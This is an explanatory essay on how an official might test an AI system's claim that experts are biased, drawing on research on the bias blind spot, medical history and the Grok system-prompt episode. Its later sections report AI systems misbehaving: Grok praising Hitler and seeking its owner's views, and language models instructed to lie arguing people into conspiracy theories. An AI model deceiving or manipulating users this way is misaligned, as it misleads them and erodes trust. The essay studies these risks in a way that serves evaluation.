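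Ballantyne reports three explanations. People judge themselves by looking inward, which doesn't reveal most biases, but judge others by their behavior. They assume they see the world as it is, so they conclude that an informed person who disagrees must be biased. And they like to think well of themselves. In one survey, 94 percent of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

He compares a thinker who knows about the blind spot to a pilot above 10,000 feet who knows that a lack of oxygen impairs her judgment without her noticing. Feeling clear-headed gives her no reason to trust her fuel calculations. She needs an oxygen detector, or some other method that altitude does not affect.

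Later studies found the same gap in people's ratings, but its meaning is less certain. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) notes that Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated the 2002 results in preregistered experiments. The 2022 paper's own two experiments, with 1,057 people and 18 biases, also found the gap. In the first, participants rated themselves 4.20 on average on a seven-point scale and rated the average respondent 4.73.

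Mandel and colleagues doubt, however, that the gap is mainly an error in self-knowledge. Participants in these studies first read that people in general show a bias, and then rate the average person. A high rating may just repeat what the researchers told them, which implies little about any one participant. In the 2002 study, people rated one of their own parents about the same as themselves on nearly every bias. In the second experiment, participants said they relied more on behavior than on introspection even when judging themselves, and their relative reliance on introspection explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the blind spot.

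This weakens Ballantyne's argument but doesn't justify self-exculpation. A dissenter still needs evidence of being unbiased, and feeling fair is poor evidence if introspection can't detect most biases. Intelligence is no guarantee of being unbiased either. Mandel and colleagues found slightly larger blind spots in people who scored higher on a reasoning test, and this was not because those people were more resistant to the biases.

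These results concern people, so the official cannot assume that an AI system has the same blind spot. She could ask it to rate itself, the average dietician and another AI system on the same list of biases, without first telling it that everyone has them. If it rates itself as the least biased, it may have a blind spot or it may be right. To find out which, she could give it two copies of a study, identical except that one names a candy maker as the funder and the other names a health charity, and compare its verdicts. Like the pilot's oxygen detector, this test would not rely on self-assessment.

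### Whether the AI shares the bias

Attributing a consensus to a biasing factor works only if the dissenter is free of that factor. Otherwise, the argument discredits both sides. This condition is especially hard for an AI system to meet, because it learned about diet largely from the dieticians' own writing. Developers also typically adjust a language model using people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings may pass on the raters' preferences. Raters who think chocolate is harmless might mark down a correct warning, and raters who enjoy stories about corrupt companies might reward one that is false.

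A system that dissents has not just copied the field's conclusion, so the official should ask what led it to a different one. It could give several answers, and how good each one is depends on what it says caused the field's error.

The system could point to new data, such as hospital records that the dieticians never had. The official can confirm that the records exist and ask the dieticians whether they knew of them. The system would then be claiming that the dieticians lacked evidence, rather than that they were biased. That claim is usually easier to defend because it doesn't require the system to read the same evidence better than the specialists do.

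The AI could point to an independent method, such as reanalyzing the raw data from old studies under rules that someone else fixed in advance. This helps if the dieticians misread good data, but not if the data were bad.

The AI could also say that it lacks the motive, because nobody pays it a research grant. That only partly answers a charge about money, since the people who wrote its training text did have grants, and its developer may have customers in the candy business or a rival one. Christensen allows that a person who knows she took no money can use that fact when everyone on one side of a dispute was paid to take that side. But an AI system is poorly placed to know what its developer was paid for, so the official should ask the developer.

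"I have considered my own biases and corrected for them" is a much weaker reply. Ballantyne reports that psychologists are pessimistic about whether people, even trained psychologists, can do this. One standard technique, arguing against one's own first judgment, can backfire by making people surer that they were right. An AI system may do better, but the official would need to see that in its behavior.

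### Too many biased experts

Frances also argues that the more often dissenters are right to blame bias for the majority's rejection of their views, the less often a minority view is reasonable. Suppose ten philosophers hold five minority views each, some of them shared, for a total of thirty. In fifteen of the thirty cases, the majority rejects the view only because a pervasive bias has led it to misread the available evidence. The evidence favors the ten in those fifteen cases, but their profession misreads the evidence on half of these questions. Since the ten are average members of that profession, it would be surprising if they had read the evidence well themselves.

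An AI system that learned nutrition from dieticians faces the same problem. If it reviews thirty settled questions in the field and blames bias for the consensus on fifteen of them, it also gives the official a reason to distrust much of what it learned. She should therefore ask how often it blames bias.

The argument is weaker against a single accusation, because a field can have one bad blind spot and still train people well. It is also weaker against a dissenter who has records or a method the field lacks. Frances's ten philosophers are ordinary members of their field working from widely available evidence, while a system with its own records or a method that others can check depends less on the field's judgment.

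Frances also thinks that a dissenter usually needs some evidence of bias besides the minority view and the survey showing that it is unpopular. He allows an exception for someone extremely confident of a view, who may be horrified by the survey, find that no other explanation fits, and reasonably guess at bias. But he doubts that the initial confidence was reasonable. If the AI system first mentions bias after the official tells it about the 97 percent, she should ask what evidence of bias it had before that.

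### Grok's instruction about the media

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok in advance to assume media bias. It did this through Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's question. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that lines added to the publicly posted prompt on a Sunday evening included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Fortune (2025), which dates the change to the Monday, reports that xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

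Fortune also describes a milder instruction from two months earlier, which warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Under that rule, Grok could still examine a report and find it sound. Under the July wording, Grok had to assume bias before it had seen the report, the reporter or the subject. In Ballantyne's terms, xAI supplied the conclusion that the opponent is biased without naming a biasing factor or requiring Grok to look for anything that might counteract one, such as an editor or a fact-checker.

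Grok's instruction was narrower than a general order to distrust experts. It covered journalists' "subjective viewpoints", which are not a scientific consensus, and Grok could still accept the facts a newspaper reported. But a developer could easily write the same instruction about dieticians.

Such a premise would pass the independence test. The developer wrote it before the system examined any evidence on chocolate, so it could not rest on the system's reasoning about chocolate. But it would be useless to the official, because the system would call the dieticians biased whether they were right or wrong. Besides checking independence, she therefore needs evidence that the premise is true of these dieticians.

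xAI soon changed the wording. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that the company apologized and temporarily rolled back the prompt after Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. On July 11 it told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. For Grok 4, the model xAI released that month, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes instructions to look for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic, along with a warning that subjective media sources may be biased.

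Grok 4 may also have been biased toward its owner's views. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked the model what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI said it had changed the prompts to mitigate this and had published the details. A user who asked Grok 4 why journalists were wrong could have received an answer shaped by both the warning about the media and its owner's opinions. The official should therefore ask the supplier for the system prompt and check whether it instructs the system to take a particular view of dieticians.

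## Checking the explanation against evidence

An explanation can meet the independence condition and still be false. If the AI system tells the official that every large study used a questionnaire that grouped all types of chocolate together, its explanation meets the condition because it doesn't assume that chocolate causes schizophrenia. She still has to find out whether the studies did this, and whether it is the reason dieticians think chocolate is safe. She can use five checks, the early ones requiring little more than a library. If the explanation fails one of those, she may not need to do the rest.

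### Was the cause there in time?

A cause has to come before its effect, so the official should ask for the dates of the earliest document showing the alleged cause at work and the earliest document showing that specialists already agreed. If textbooks called chocolate harmless in 1960 and the questionnaire dates from 1985, the questionnaire did not create the belief. It may have sustained the belief, but that is a weaker claim, and the system should restate its explanation accordingly. If the methods sections list candy bars separately, the explanation is wrong.

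A well-known explanation of a medical error does badly on this check. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid and stress. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the major cause is a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. According to the usual account, which comes largely from Warren and Marshall, doctors had missed it because of a single 1954 paper. In it, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in any of their stomach linings. He had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and his authority supposedly stopped research on them for decades.

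Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked what doctors thought before Palmer published. They searched PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers, obtained 162, and read every passage with a word containing "bacter" or "spiroch". Only four papers named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely included them in a list. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Doctors writing in English had mostly abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer's paper appeared, so the paper cannot be the main reason they abandoned it.

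The search may have missed relevant papers because it left out other languages and because PubMed had labeled 80 of the 186 results automatically. Radomski and colleagues also wanted to count how often other researchers cited Palmer, but the citation records for 1950 to 1970 are too sparse. Even so, the official's staff could run a similar search on the chocolate literature in a few weeks, without knowing much about diet.

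### Does belief follow exposure?

If the questionnaire misled dieticians, those in countries that never used it should be less sure that chocolate is safe. If grants misled them, dieticians without grants should be less sure. The agency may already be able to test both explanations with its own survey, if it recorded where and when respondents trained and who funded them.

If exposed and unexposed dieticians hold the belief equally often, that counts against the explanation. The AI system can reply that the unexposed dieticians copied the exposed ones, which does happen. But it could give the same reply whenever a comparison contradicted its explanation, so the official should accept the reply only if citations show the copying.

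Finding a difference does not prove the explanation either, since candy makers may fund researchers who already agree with them. A better comparison is a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to researchers' opinions determines who is exposed to the funding. Suppose one country banned industry grants for nutrition research in 2010 and its neighbor did not. If the grants had been shaping conclusions, the two countries' published verdicts on chocolate should have diverged in the years that followed.

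### Do experts change their minds?

If the system's explanation is that the experts lacked information, the official can supply it. She could send the hidden trial to half of a random sample of dieticians and an unrelated trial of similar length to the other half, and ask both groups how confident they are before and after reading. Comparing the two groups helps her distinguish persuasion by the hidden trial from politeness or a change of mood in the profession.

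If the dieticians read the trial carefully and don't change their minds, unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain their belief. They may have a good reason, such as a flaw in the trial, so she should ask for their reasons in writing. If the system responds that they are too biased to be persuaded by evidence, it has replaced its explanation with a new one, which has to go through the checks from the beginning.

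Cytologists gave up 48 chromosomes for 46 once they could read the new images, but ulcer researchers kept their view despite reports of bacteria in the stomach. Radomski and colleagues cite several groups who reported such bacteria, some before Palmer's paper and some after it. These researchers did not think the bacteria helped cause ulcers, and they still believed that healthy stomachs are sterile. Others had long dismissed bacteria in ulcers as accidental, or as having arrived after the tissue was damaged. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up.

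So doctors who had the supposedly missing evidence still held the old view, and a better explanation has to account for why they gave that evidence so little weight. Radomski and colleagues offer several possible reasons, without claiming to know how much each contributed. Treatments that reduced acid worked, especially an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories could not reproduce their results. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which made stress look like a cause.

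### Does the answer change when someone redoes the work?

Redoing a study without its alleged flaw costs more and usually takes a specialist. In the chocolate example, a research team could give the same people both the old questionnaire and one that lists candy bars separately. If the new one also shows no harm, then the old one was crude, but that wasn't why it showed no harm.

Palmer's stain looks like an easy case for this check. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, identify the stain as the main difference between his method and Warren and Marshall's. Palmer used hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which is excellent for showing tissue structure, while Warren and Marshall used silver, which shows the bacteria well. Freedberg and Barron had already warned that Palmer's kind of stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper,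 so the flaw was real and he could have avoided it.

It is less clear that the flaw was big enough to explain Palmer's result. Probably more than half of Americans carried the bacterium in the early 1950s, but Palmer found it in none of his subjects. Alwahaibi, in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of routine hematoxylin and eosin* (2026), compared stains on 816 stomach biopsies. A different examiner read each stain without seeing the other results. H&E detected 51.6 percent of the infections that Giemsa detected, which many laboratories prefer for this bacterium. If half of Palmer's subjects were infected and he had detected infections at that rate, he would have found about 300 cases.

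Other pathologists have seen the bacteria with H&E. Rollason, Stone and Rhodes found spiral bacteria in 42.6 percent of 310 specimens and described them as faint but visible with that stain. According to NSTA, the American association of science teachers, Warren first noticed the bacteria on an H&E slide in 1979 and ordered a silver stain to see them better.

The stain could explain why Palmer missed many infections but not why he missed them all, so something else must have contributed to his result. He may not have known what to look for, as today's examiners do. His samples may also have been poor, because he took them with a suction instrument and couldn't see the stomach. Pathologists rarely had well-preserved stomach tissue from living patients until flexible endoscopes arrived in the 1970s. The best test would be to stain his own specimens with silver, if any survive.

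When an AI system claims that experts lacked evidence, an evaluator should ask it to show that the experts' method would have missed as much evidence as the claim implies, not just that the method could miss something.

### Does the explanation predict errors nobody has looked for?

This check usually takes the most work, because somebody has to do new research. It is also the hardest to pass with a story made up after the fact. Before anyone looks, the official asks the system to write down which other foods the questionnaire should have misjudged and which it should have gotten right. For example, the system might predict that the questionnaire misjudged cheese, which has a single entry, but got fish right, because it lists every species.

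She then pays a team to study some foods from each list, without telling them which list a food came from. If errors turn up equally often in both lists, the explanation fails the test. A prediction such as "there will be other mistakes in nutrition research" would be useless, because almost any field contains other mistakes, whatever their cause.

### Which patients should doctors test for a heart attack?

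Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, applied several of these checks to emergency doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a new blockage in the arteries that feed the heart. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the work in 2022. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into those arteries. It is expensive and carries some risk, and some patients have an exercise test first. The dissenter was a statistical model whose predictions conflicted with doctors' decisions about individual patients, not with a doctrine they had all endorsed.

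The data covered 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to one top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested patients on 2.9 percent of these visits. The model learned from the tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, meaning either bypass surgery or a stent to open the artery. It could use 16,405 facts available when a patient arrived, including past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom. Mullainathan and Obermeyer then compared its predictions with what happened to patients whose records they had left out of the training data.

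When doctors had tested a patient the model rated as low risk, the test result showed whether the doctor or the model was right. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1 percent of tests led to treatment, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 for each year of life saved, which is within the common standard of $150,000, but the model could identify in advance the 62 percent of tests that did not meet that standard.

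The opposite disagreement, in which the model predicted high risk but doctors did not test, was harder to judge. Doctors tested only 38.3 percent of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, and nobody knew what tests on the others would have found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume that the model was right, because doctors can see how a patient looks and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the model had neither kind of information. If its predictions were correct, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of patients. An evaluator who counted every disagreement as a doctor's mistake would have blamed doctors for many mistakes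 they did not make.

The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Emergency doctors generally consider testing when the risk of a serious heart problem in that period is above 2 percent. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1 percent, so doctors were right not to test most of them. In the model's two highest-risk groups, which held less than 1 percent of the untested patients, the rate was 8.3 percent.

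If doctors had recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and standard for anyone with a suspected heart problem. Some high-risk untested patients never got one, apparently because their doctors suspected nothing, and 4.3 percent of them had a serious heart problem within 30 days.

The strongest evidence came from a natural experiment. Some triage shifts, the teams that first see arriving patients, send more people for testing than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived at similar times, so they could treat the shift each patient got as close to random. On average, patients seen by high-testing shifts were no healthier afterward. But among the highest-risk patients, being seen by one of the shifts that tested most lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5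 percentage points, or roughly a third.

This result assumes that shifts affect long-term health only through testing and that different shifts receive similar patients. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ detectably between shifts, and their predicted risk differed only slightly. The experiment provides no evidence about patients who would have gone untested even on the shifts that test most often. With those reservations, it shows that the doctors were wrong about some high-risk patients, which is the first-order case, but not why they were wrong.

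### Tracing the doctors' errors to habits of judgment

To find out why, Mullainathan and Obermeyer asked what kind of reasoning would reproduce the doctors' choices. They built a series of simpler models, each limited to a set number of variables. The model that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, and the one that best predicted test results used 224. The extra variables helped predict who had a blockage but not whom the doctors would test. The doctors seemed to use a few dozen facts fairly well and neglect many others that were individually minor but mattered together.

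Chest pain stood out among the 49. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. The researchers considered two explanations, each of which predicts further errors: chest pain is vivid, and it is the textbook sign of a heart attack.

If doctors give too much weight to whatever is vivid, they should also overuse a patient's age and sex, which open almost every case report, and underuse old laboratory results and vital signs, which are tedious to read. Both predictions held in the data. If doctors go by resemblance to a typical case, they should overreact to symptoms that are more common in people with a blockage than in people without one. Nine of the sixteen symptoms examined met that definition. Once the researchers accounted for those nine, symptoms in general no longer predicted extra testing, so resemblance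 probably matters more than vividness for symptoms.

An odd result for one symptom had suggested a cause, which then predicted errors in how doctors used other information. This is a small version of the fifth check, but it is weaker than the one proposed for the questionnaire because the predictions and the first clue came from the same hospital's records, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their work exploratory. Some of the apparent overreaction could also reflect things doctors saw but nobody recorded.

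They repeated part of the study on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients in Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. Again they found both too many tests and too few, and a simple model matched doctors' choices best. But they could not repeat the natural experiment, because insurance claims don't include ECGs or shift times. None of this is a randomized trial, which would be the firmest way to learn whether testing the neglected patients saves lives.

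The model only identified patients on whom it and the doctors disagreed. Two researchers with medical and economic training worked out the explanation. If an AI system can write its own explanation, the evaluator does not have to think of one, but she still has to do all the checking.

### A scale that may miss what hurts

The doctors in the heart study misused information they had. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the standard scale radiologists use to grade knee arthritis from X-rays, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Black patients report much more pain than would be expected from their grades, and some people concluded that part of the pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes the competing explanation,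 that the scale leaves out features of the knee that cause pain.

The study used records of 4,172 people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The researchers in effect regraded the X-rays without the standard grading scale. They trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 of the patients to predict how much pain each patient reported, then tested it on the other 1,295, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes. If the standard grade already captured everything in an X-ray that bears on pain, the network should have explained the racial gap in pain no better than the grade did, and the criticism of the grading scale would have failed.

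The network's score accounted for 43 percent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9 percent for the standard grade. That is 4.7 times as much, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 11.8. National Academies slides on the study give smaller improvements for the gaps by income (2.0 times) and education (3.6 times).

More than half of the racial gap remained, so causes outside the knee may still matter. The network's results also did not identify the features that radiologists miss. Saying that the scale leaves something out is more specific than saying that radiologists are biased, but nobody can look for an unidentified feature on an X-ray.

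The slides also infer from an image of the knee predicting pain that the pain is in the knee. This inference needs care. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on X-rays from the same arthritis project and predicted, better than chance, whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Knees presumably do not show either habit, so the networks were probably using other clues, such as which clinic had taken the picture. A network that predicts pain could do the same. This possibility does not refute the 2021 result, but it makes the network's predictions weaker evidence that the scale misses a cause of pain.

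*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) used the knee study as its main example of an algorithm built to reduce a health disparity. This suggests the study was influential, but it does not replicate the result. It would be more informative to test the network on patients from other hospitals and to find out which parts of the image it responds to.

### Why motive is hardest to check

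The official can easily trace a dietician's grants, but not how they affect the dietician's judgment. An honest dietician and a compromised one may take the same grant, publish the same conclusion and give the same reasons for it. Asking them is also unreliable, because people are poor at detecting their own biases.

An explanation that blames a motive is easier to check if the motive predicts a pattern that honest error would not produce, or the reverse. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this approach to examine health policymakers' long-held assumption that doctors order too many tests because they or their hospitals earn more that way. They reasoned that if doctors judged risk correctly and only money distorted their decisions, there would be too many tests but never too few. In fact, doctors also failed to test patients who needed it, so money could not be the whole explanation.

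An official who believed money was the problem might have rewarded doctors for testing less, which could have discouraged tests that save lives. The shifts that tested least cut useful tests along with useless ones. They tested 0.4 percent of the lowest-risk patients and 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 3.0 percent and 32.3 percent on the shifts that tested most.

The best-known measurement of how sponsorship affects research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favorable results 27 percent more often and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. The usual signs of a badly run study did not explain the difference. Companies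 may instead compare their products with weak ones, leave disappointing studies unpublished, or sponsor research mainly on products that already look promising. Only some of these explanations would mean that funding had biased anyone's judgment.

The size of the effect matters as much as its cause. Even if sponsorship produced the whole difference in conclusions, about three out of four favorable conclusions in the sponsored studies would have been favorable anyway. An effect of that size can bias a body of research, but it probably couldn't produce 97 percent agreement alone. If an AI system blames candy makers' money for the consensus on chocolate, the official should ask how large an effect it is assuming and where anyone has measured one like it. She can also have someone compare the sponsored studies of chocolate with the independent ones. If both find no harm, and the independent ones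 were large enough to detect it, the AI's explanation fails regardless of how much the candy makers spent.

### From a flaw in the field to this belief

Every field has flaws, even those whose conclusions are correct. This is one reason to compare the explanation with one for a control consensus. An AI system that searches nutrition research for sponsored trials, crude questionnaires and careless citations will find all three, but the official still needs to know whether any of them produced the belief about chocolate.

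Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe a similar gap in the opposite situation, where a person disputes an algorithm's decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and she learns that it would have rated her more highly if she had asked for more money. That seems absurd and suggests that the model makes mistakes in some cases like hers, but it does not show that the model was wrong to refuse her. To overturn the refusal, she needs evidence about her own case, such as a mistake in the income the bank has on file or an important fact the bank left out.

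The official likewise needs evidence about this belief. Suppose dieticians cite thirty studies in support of it, and twenty of them used the bad questionnaire. She can ask a statistician to examine only the other ten. If those ten could have detected the harm and found none, dieticians have good evidence that doesn't depend on the questionnaire. The system's explanation then fails, even though all its claims about the questionnaire are true. If the ten are too small to settle the question, the published case for the belief does depend on the flawed studies.

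Dieticians might still believe it for some other reason. Before they hear the system's explanation, she should ask a sample of them which findings would have to be wrong for them to change their minds. If most name the questionnaire studies, the system has probably found the cause of the belief. If most name feeding experiments that never used a questionnaire, the system has found a real flaw in the field but has not yet explained the belief.

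## How easily a false explanation is produced and believed

Most of these checks take weeks, but the official will read the system's explanation on the first day. If it is well written, she may start to believe the dissent before anyone has opened the records. She should resist that, because people and AI systems can explain almost anything, including things that never happened.

### Explaining invented events

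Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain an event in a patient's later life. The psychologist Edward Hirt gives committing suicide and contributing to the Peace Corps as examples. Some participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. Others believed it was real until the experimenters told them that nobody knew anything about the patient's later life. In both groups, explaining an event made people think it more likely. Hirt calls this the first demonstration of "explanation bias".

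The same detailed life history can support a story about despair or one about generosity. The research literature on diet is much larger than any life history, so an AI system can use it to build a story about how dieticians went wrong, whether or not they did.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether people keep a belief after its evidence is discredited. Participants read about two firefighters. In some versions the successful one took risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and in others the roles were reversed. The experimenters then revealed that they had made up both cases. Participants still tended to believe in the connection they had read about, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had thought up an explanation for it. Someone who has reasoned that a firefighter must act fast to save lives, for example, still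 has that argument after learning that the cases were invented.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) proposed that explaining an event might make it seem more likely by making it easier to imagine, whether or not the explainer finds a cause. Before the 1976 American election, he asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

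The official is at risk under either account, because the system's explanation gives her both a cause and a vivid picture of the error. The effect may be weaker for her, since she only reads the explanation, while these participants produced something themselves. But people also tend to overrate explanations when they know little about the subject or can't think of an alternative, and she is in both positions. She could ask a colleague to write an equally detailed explanation of how the dieticians reached the right conclusion, and read it alongside the system's.

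### The decimal point that nobody found

Scientists have spread an unsupported explanation of a famous mistake. Many people believe that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, although the body absorbs little of the iron in it. According to a popular story, a nineteenth-century German chemist misplaced a decimal point and gave spinach ten times its real iron content. In the story, nobody corrected the figure until the 1930s, by which time the cartoon sailor Popeye was eating spinach for strength. Terence Hamblin, a British medical researcher, told the story in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981 without giving a source.

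A misplaced decimal point is said to have exaggerated the iron content of spinach. The explanation is specific, and it would account for exactly that error. But when the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the misplaced decimal point, he found no evidence that it existed. In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010), he also describes a 1932 comic strip in which Popeye praises spinach for its vitamin A. The decimal point story was repeated in an article about how careless citation spreads false data. Rekdal (2014), in *Academic Urban Legends*, traces how academics kept the story going by citing one another instead of looking for the original figures.

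Another explanation fits a tenfold error just as well. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so dried spinach contains roughly ten times as much iron by weight. Someone could have copied a figure for dried spinach into a table of fresh vegetables. A researcher who found an inflated number in an old book would still need more evidence to tell a slip of the pen from such a mix-up.

Readers probably accepted the decimal-point story partly because the belief it explained was in fact exaggerated. The official could likewise accept a false explanation if she already suspected that chocolate was harmful. If the system's explanation is a particular error, she should ask for the document that contains it.

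### When rejection counts as support

Some explanations are hard to refute because they turn the experts' disagreement into evidence for the dissent. In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Boudry and Braeckman (2011) analyze how belief systems survive evidence against them. In their terms, an "immunizing strategy" is an argument that a defender brings in from outside to protect a belief, and an "epistemic defense mechanism" is a feature of the belief system that protects it from within.

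Conspiracy theories usually include an explanation of why the consensus is wrong. Competent conspirators would hide the evidence and deceive or recruit the experts. A believer can therefore treat missing evidence as a sign of the conspirators' skill, and an expert's denial as a sign that they deceived or recruited him.

Suppose the AI system tells the official that dieticians reject its claim about chocolate to protect the candy industry, and cites the 97 percent who reject it as confirmation. If there were a cover-up, perhaps all of them would reject the claim. But if the chocolate is harmless, 97 percent might reject the claim simply because it is false. A dietician's rejection is then only 1/0.97, or about 1.03, times as probable under a cover-up, so it is almost no evidence of one.

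The system can also protect a false explanation from contrary evidence by adding to it. If it has attributed the consensus among dieticians to industry money, and an official finds that dieticians without such money agree with the rest, the system can add that they fear their colleagues. A language model can produce another such defense in seconds.

A reviewer cannot dismiss every story of a cover-up, because tobacco companies did hide evidence of harm. Their internal documents eventually let outsiders check the accusation. Before she shows the AI any results, the reviewer should ask it which findings would make it withdraw its explanation, and hold it to its answer.

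### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how well language models can argue for conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

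The first three experiments, with 1,092, 814 and 818 participants, used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fourth divided 1,272 people among four newer models. The table gives the average change in belief for the three GPT-4o versions and three of the newer models.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
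| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers allowed the models to lie in every experiment except the third. In the first two, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against it. Participants rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and as containing more new information than its arguments against. The true side had some advantage in producing large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

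The fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories despite instructions to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. How much the official can infer from a system's persuasiveness therefore depends on the system. If it would argue equally well for a false claim, its success in persuading her is no evidence that it is right. If it tends to refuse or change sides when the facts are against it, its arguing for a claim is some evidence that the claim is true. She would need to see that behavior in tests of the system she is using, because the other three newer models usually promoted the theories as instructed.

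Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the problem but did not solve it. The share of clearly false statements in its arguments for the theories fell to 5.9 percent, from 22.8 percent for the standard model, and the effect on belief fell by about two-thirds. In 14.8 percent of these conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, often because it had started presenting the facts. In the others, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts or leaving out context. Across the three GPT-4o experiments, even the conversations that scored highest for accuracy raised belief by 5 to 12 points.

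An explanation of why people went wrong can mislead even if every statement in it is true. An AI that disagrees with dieticians could accurately list the grants they received from candy makers but leave out independent studies that reached the same conclusion they did. A fact-checker going through the list would find no mistakes.

The false beliefs were easier to correct than the firefighter experiment might suggest. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. These participants heard what was wrong with the arguments, whereas the firefighter participants learned only that the cases were invented. If the official later has to retract an explanation her agency has circulated, she should rebut each of its claims.

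Models can also change minds when there are few facts to work with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second all suspected a conspiracy. Talking to a model that argued against their suspicions reduced belief by about 7 points more than talking to a model about something unrelated, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts.

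Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about him, the model relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and it more often recommended caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. That was sensible advice, but a system could use the same methods to make the official doubt the dieticians, by dwelling on what nobody has studied and asking whether she is comfortable with those gaps.

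### Outarguing debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

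The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Four of the debaters were world champions. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

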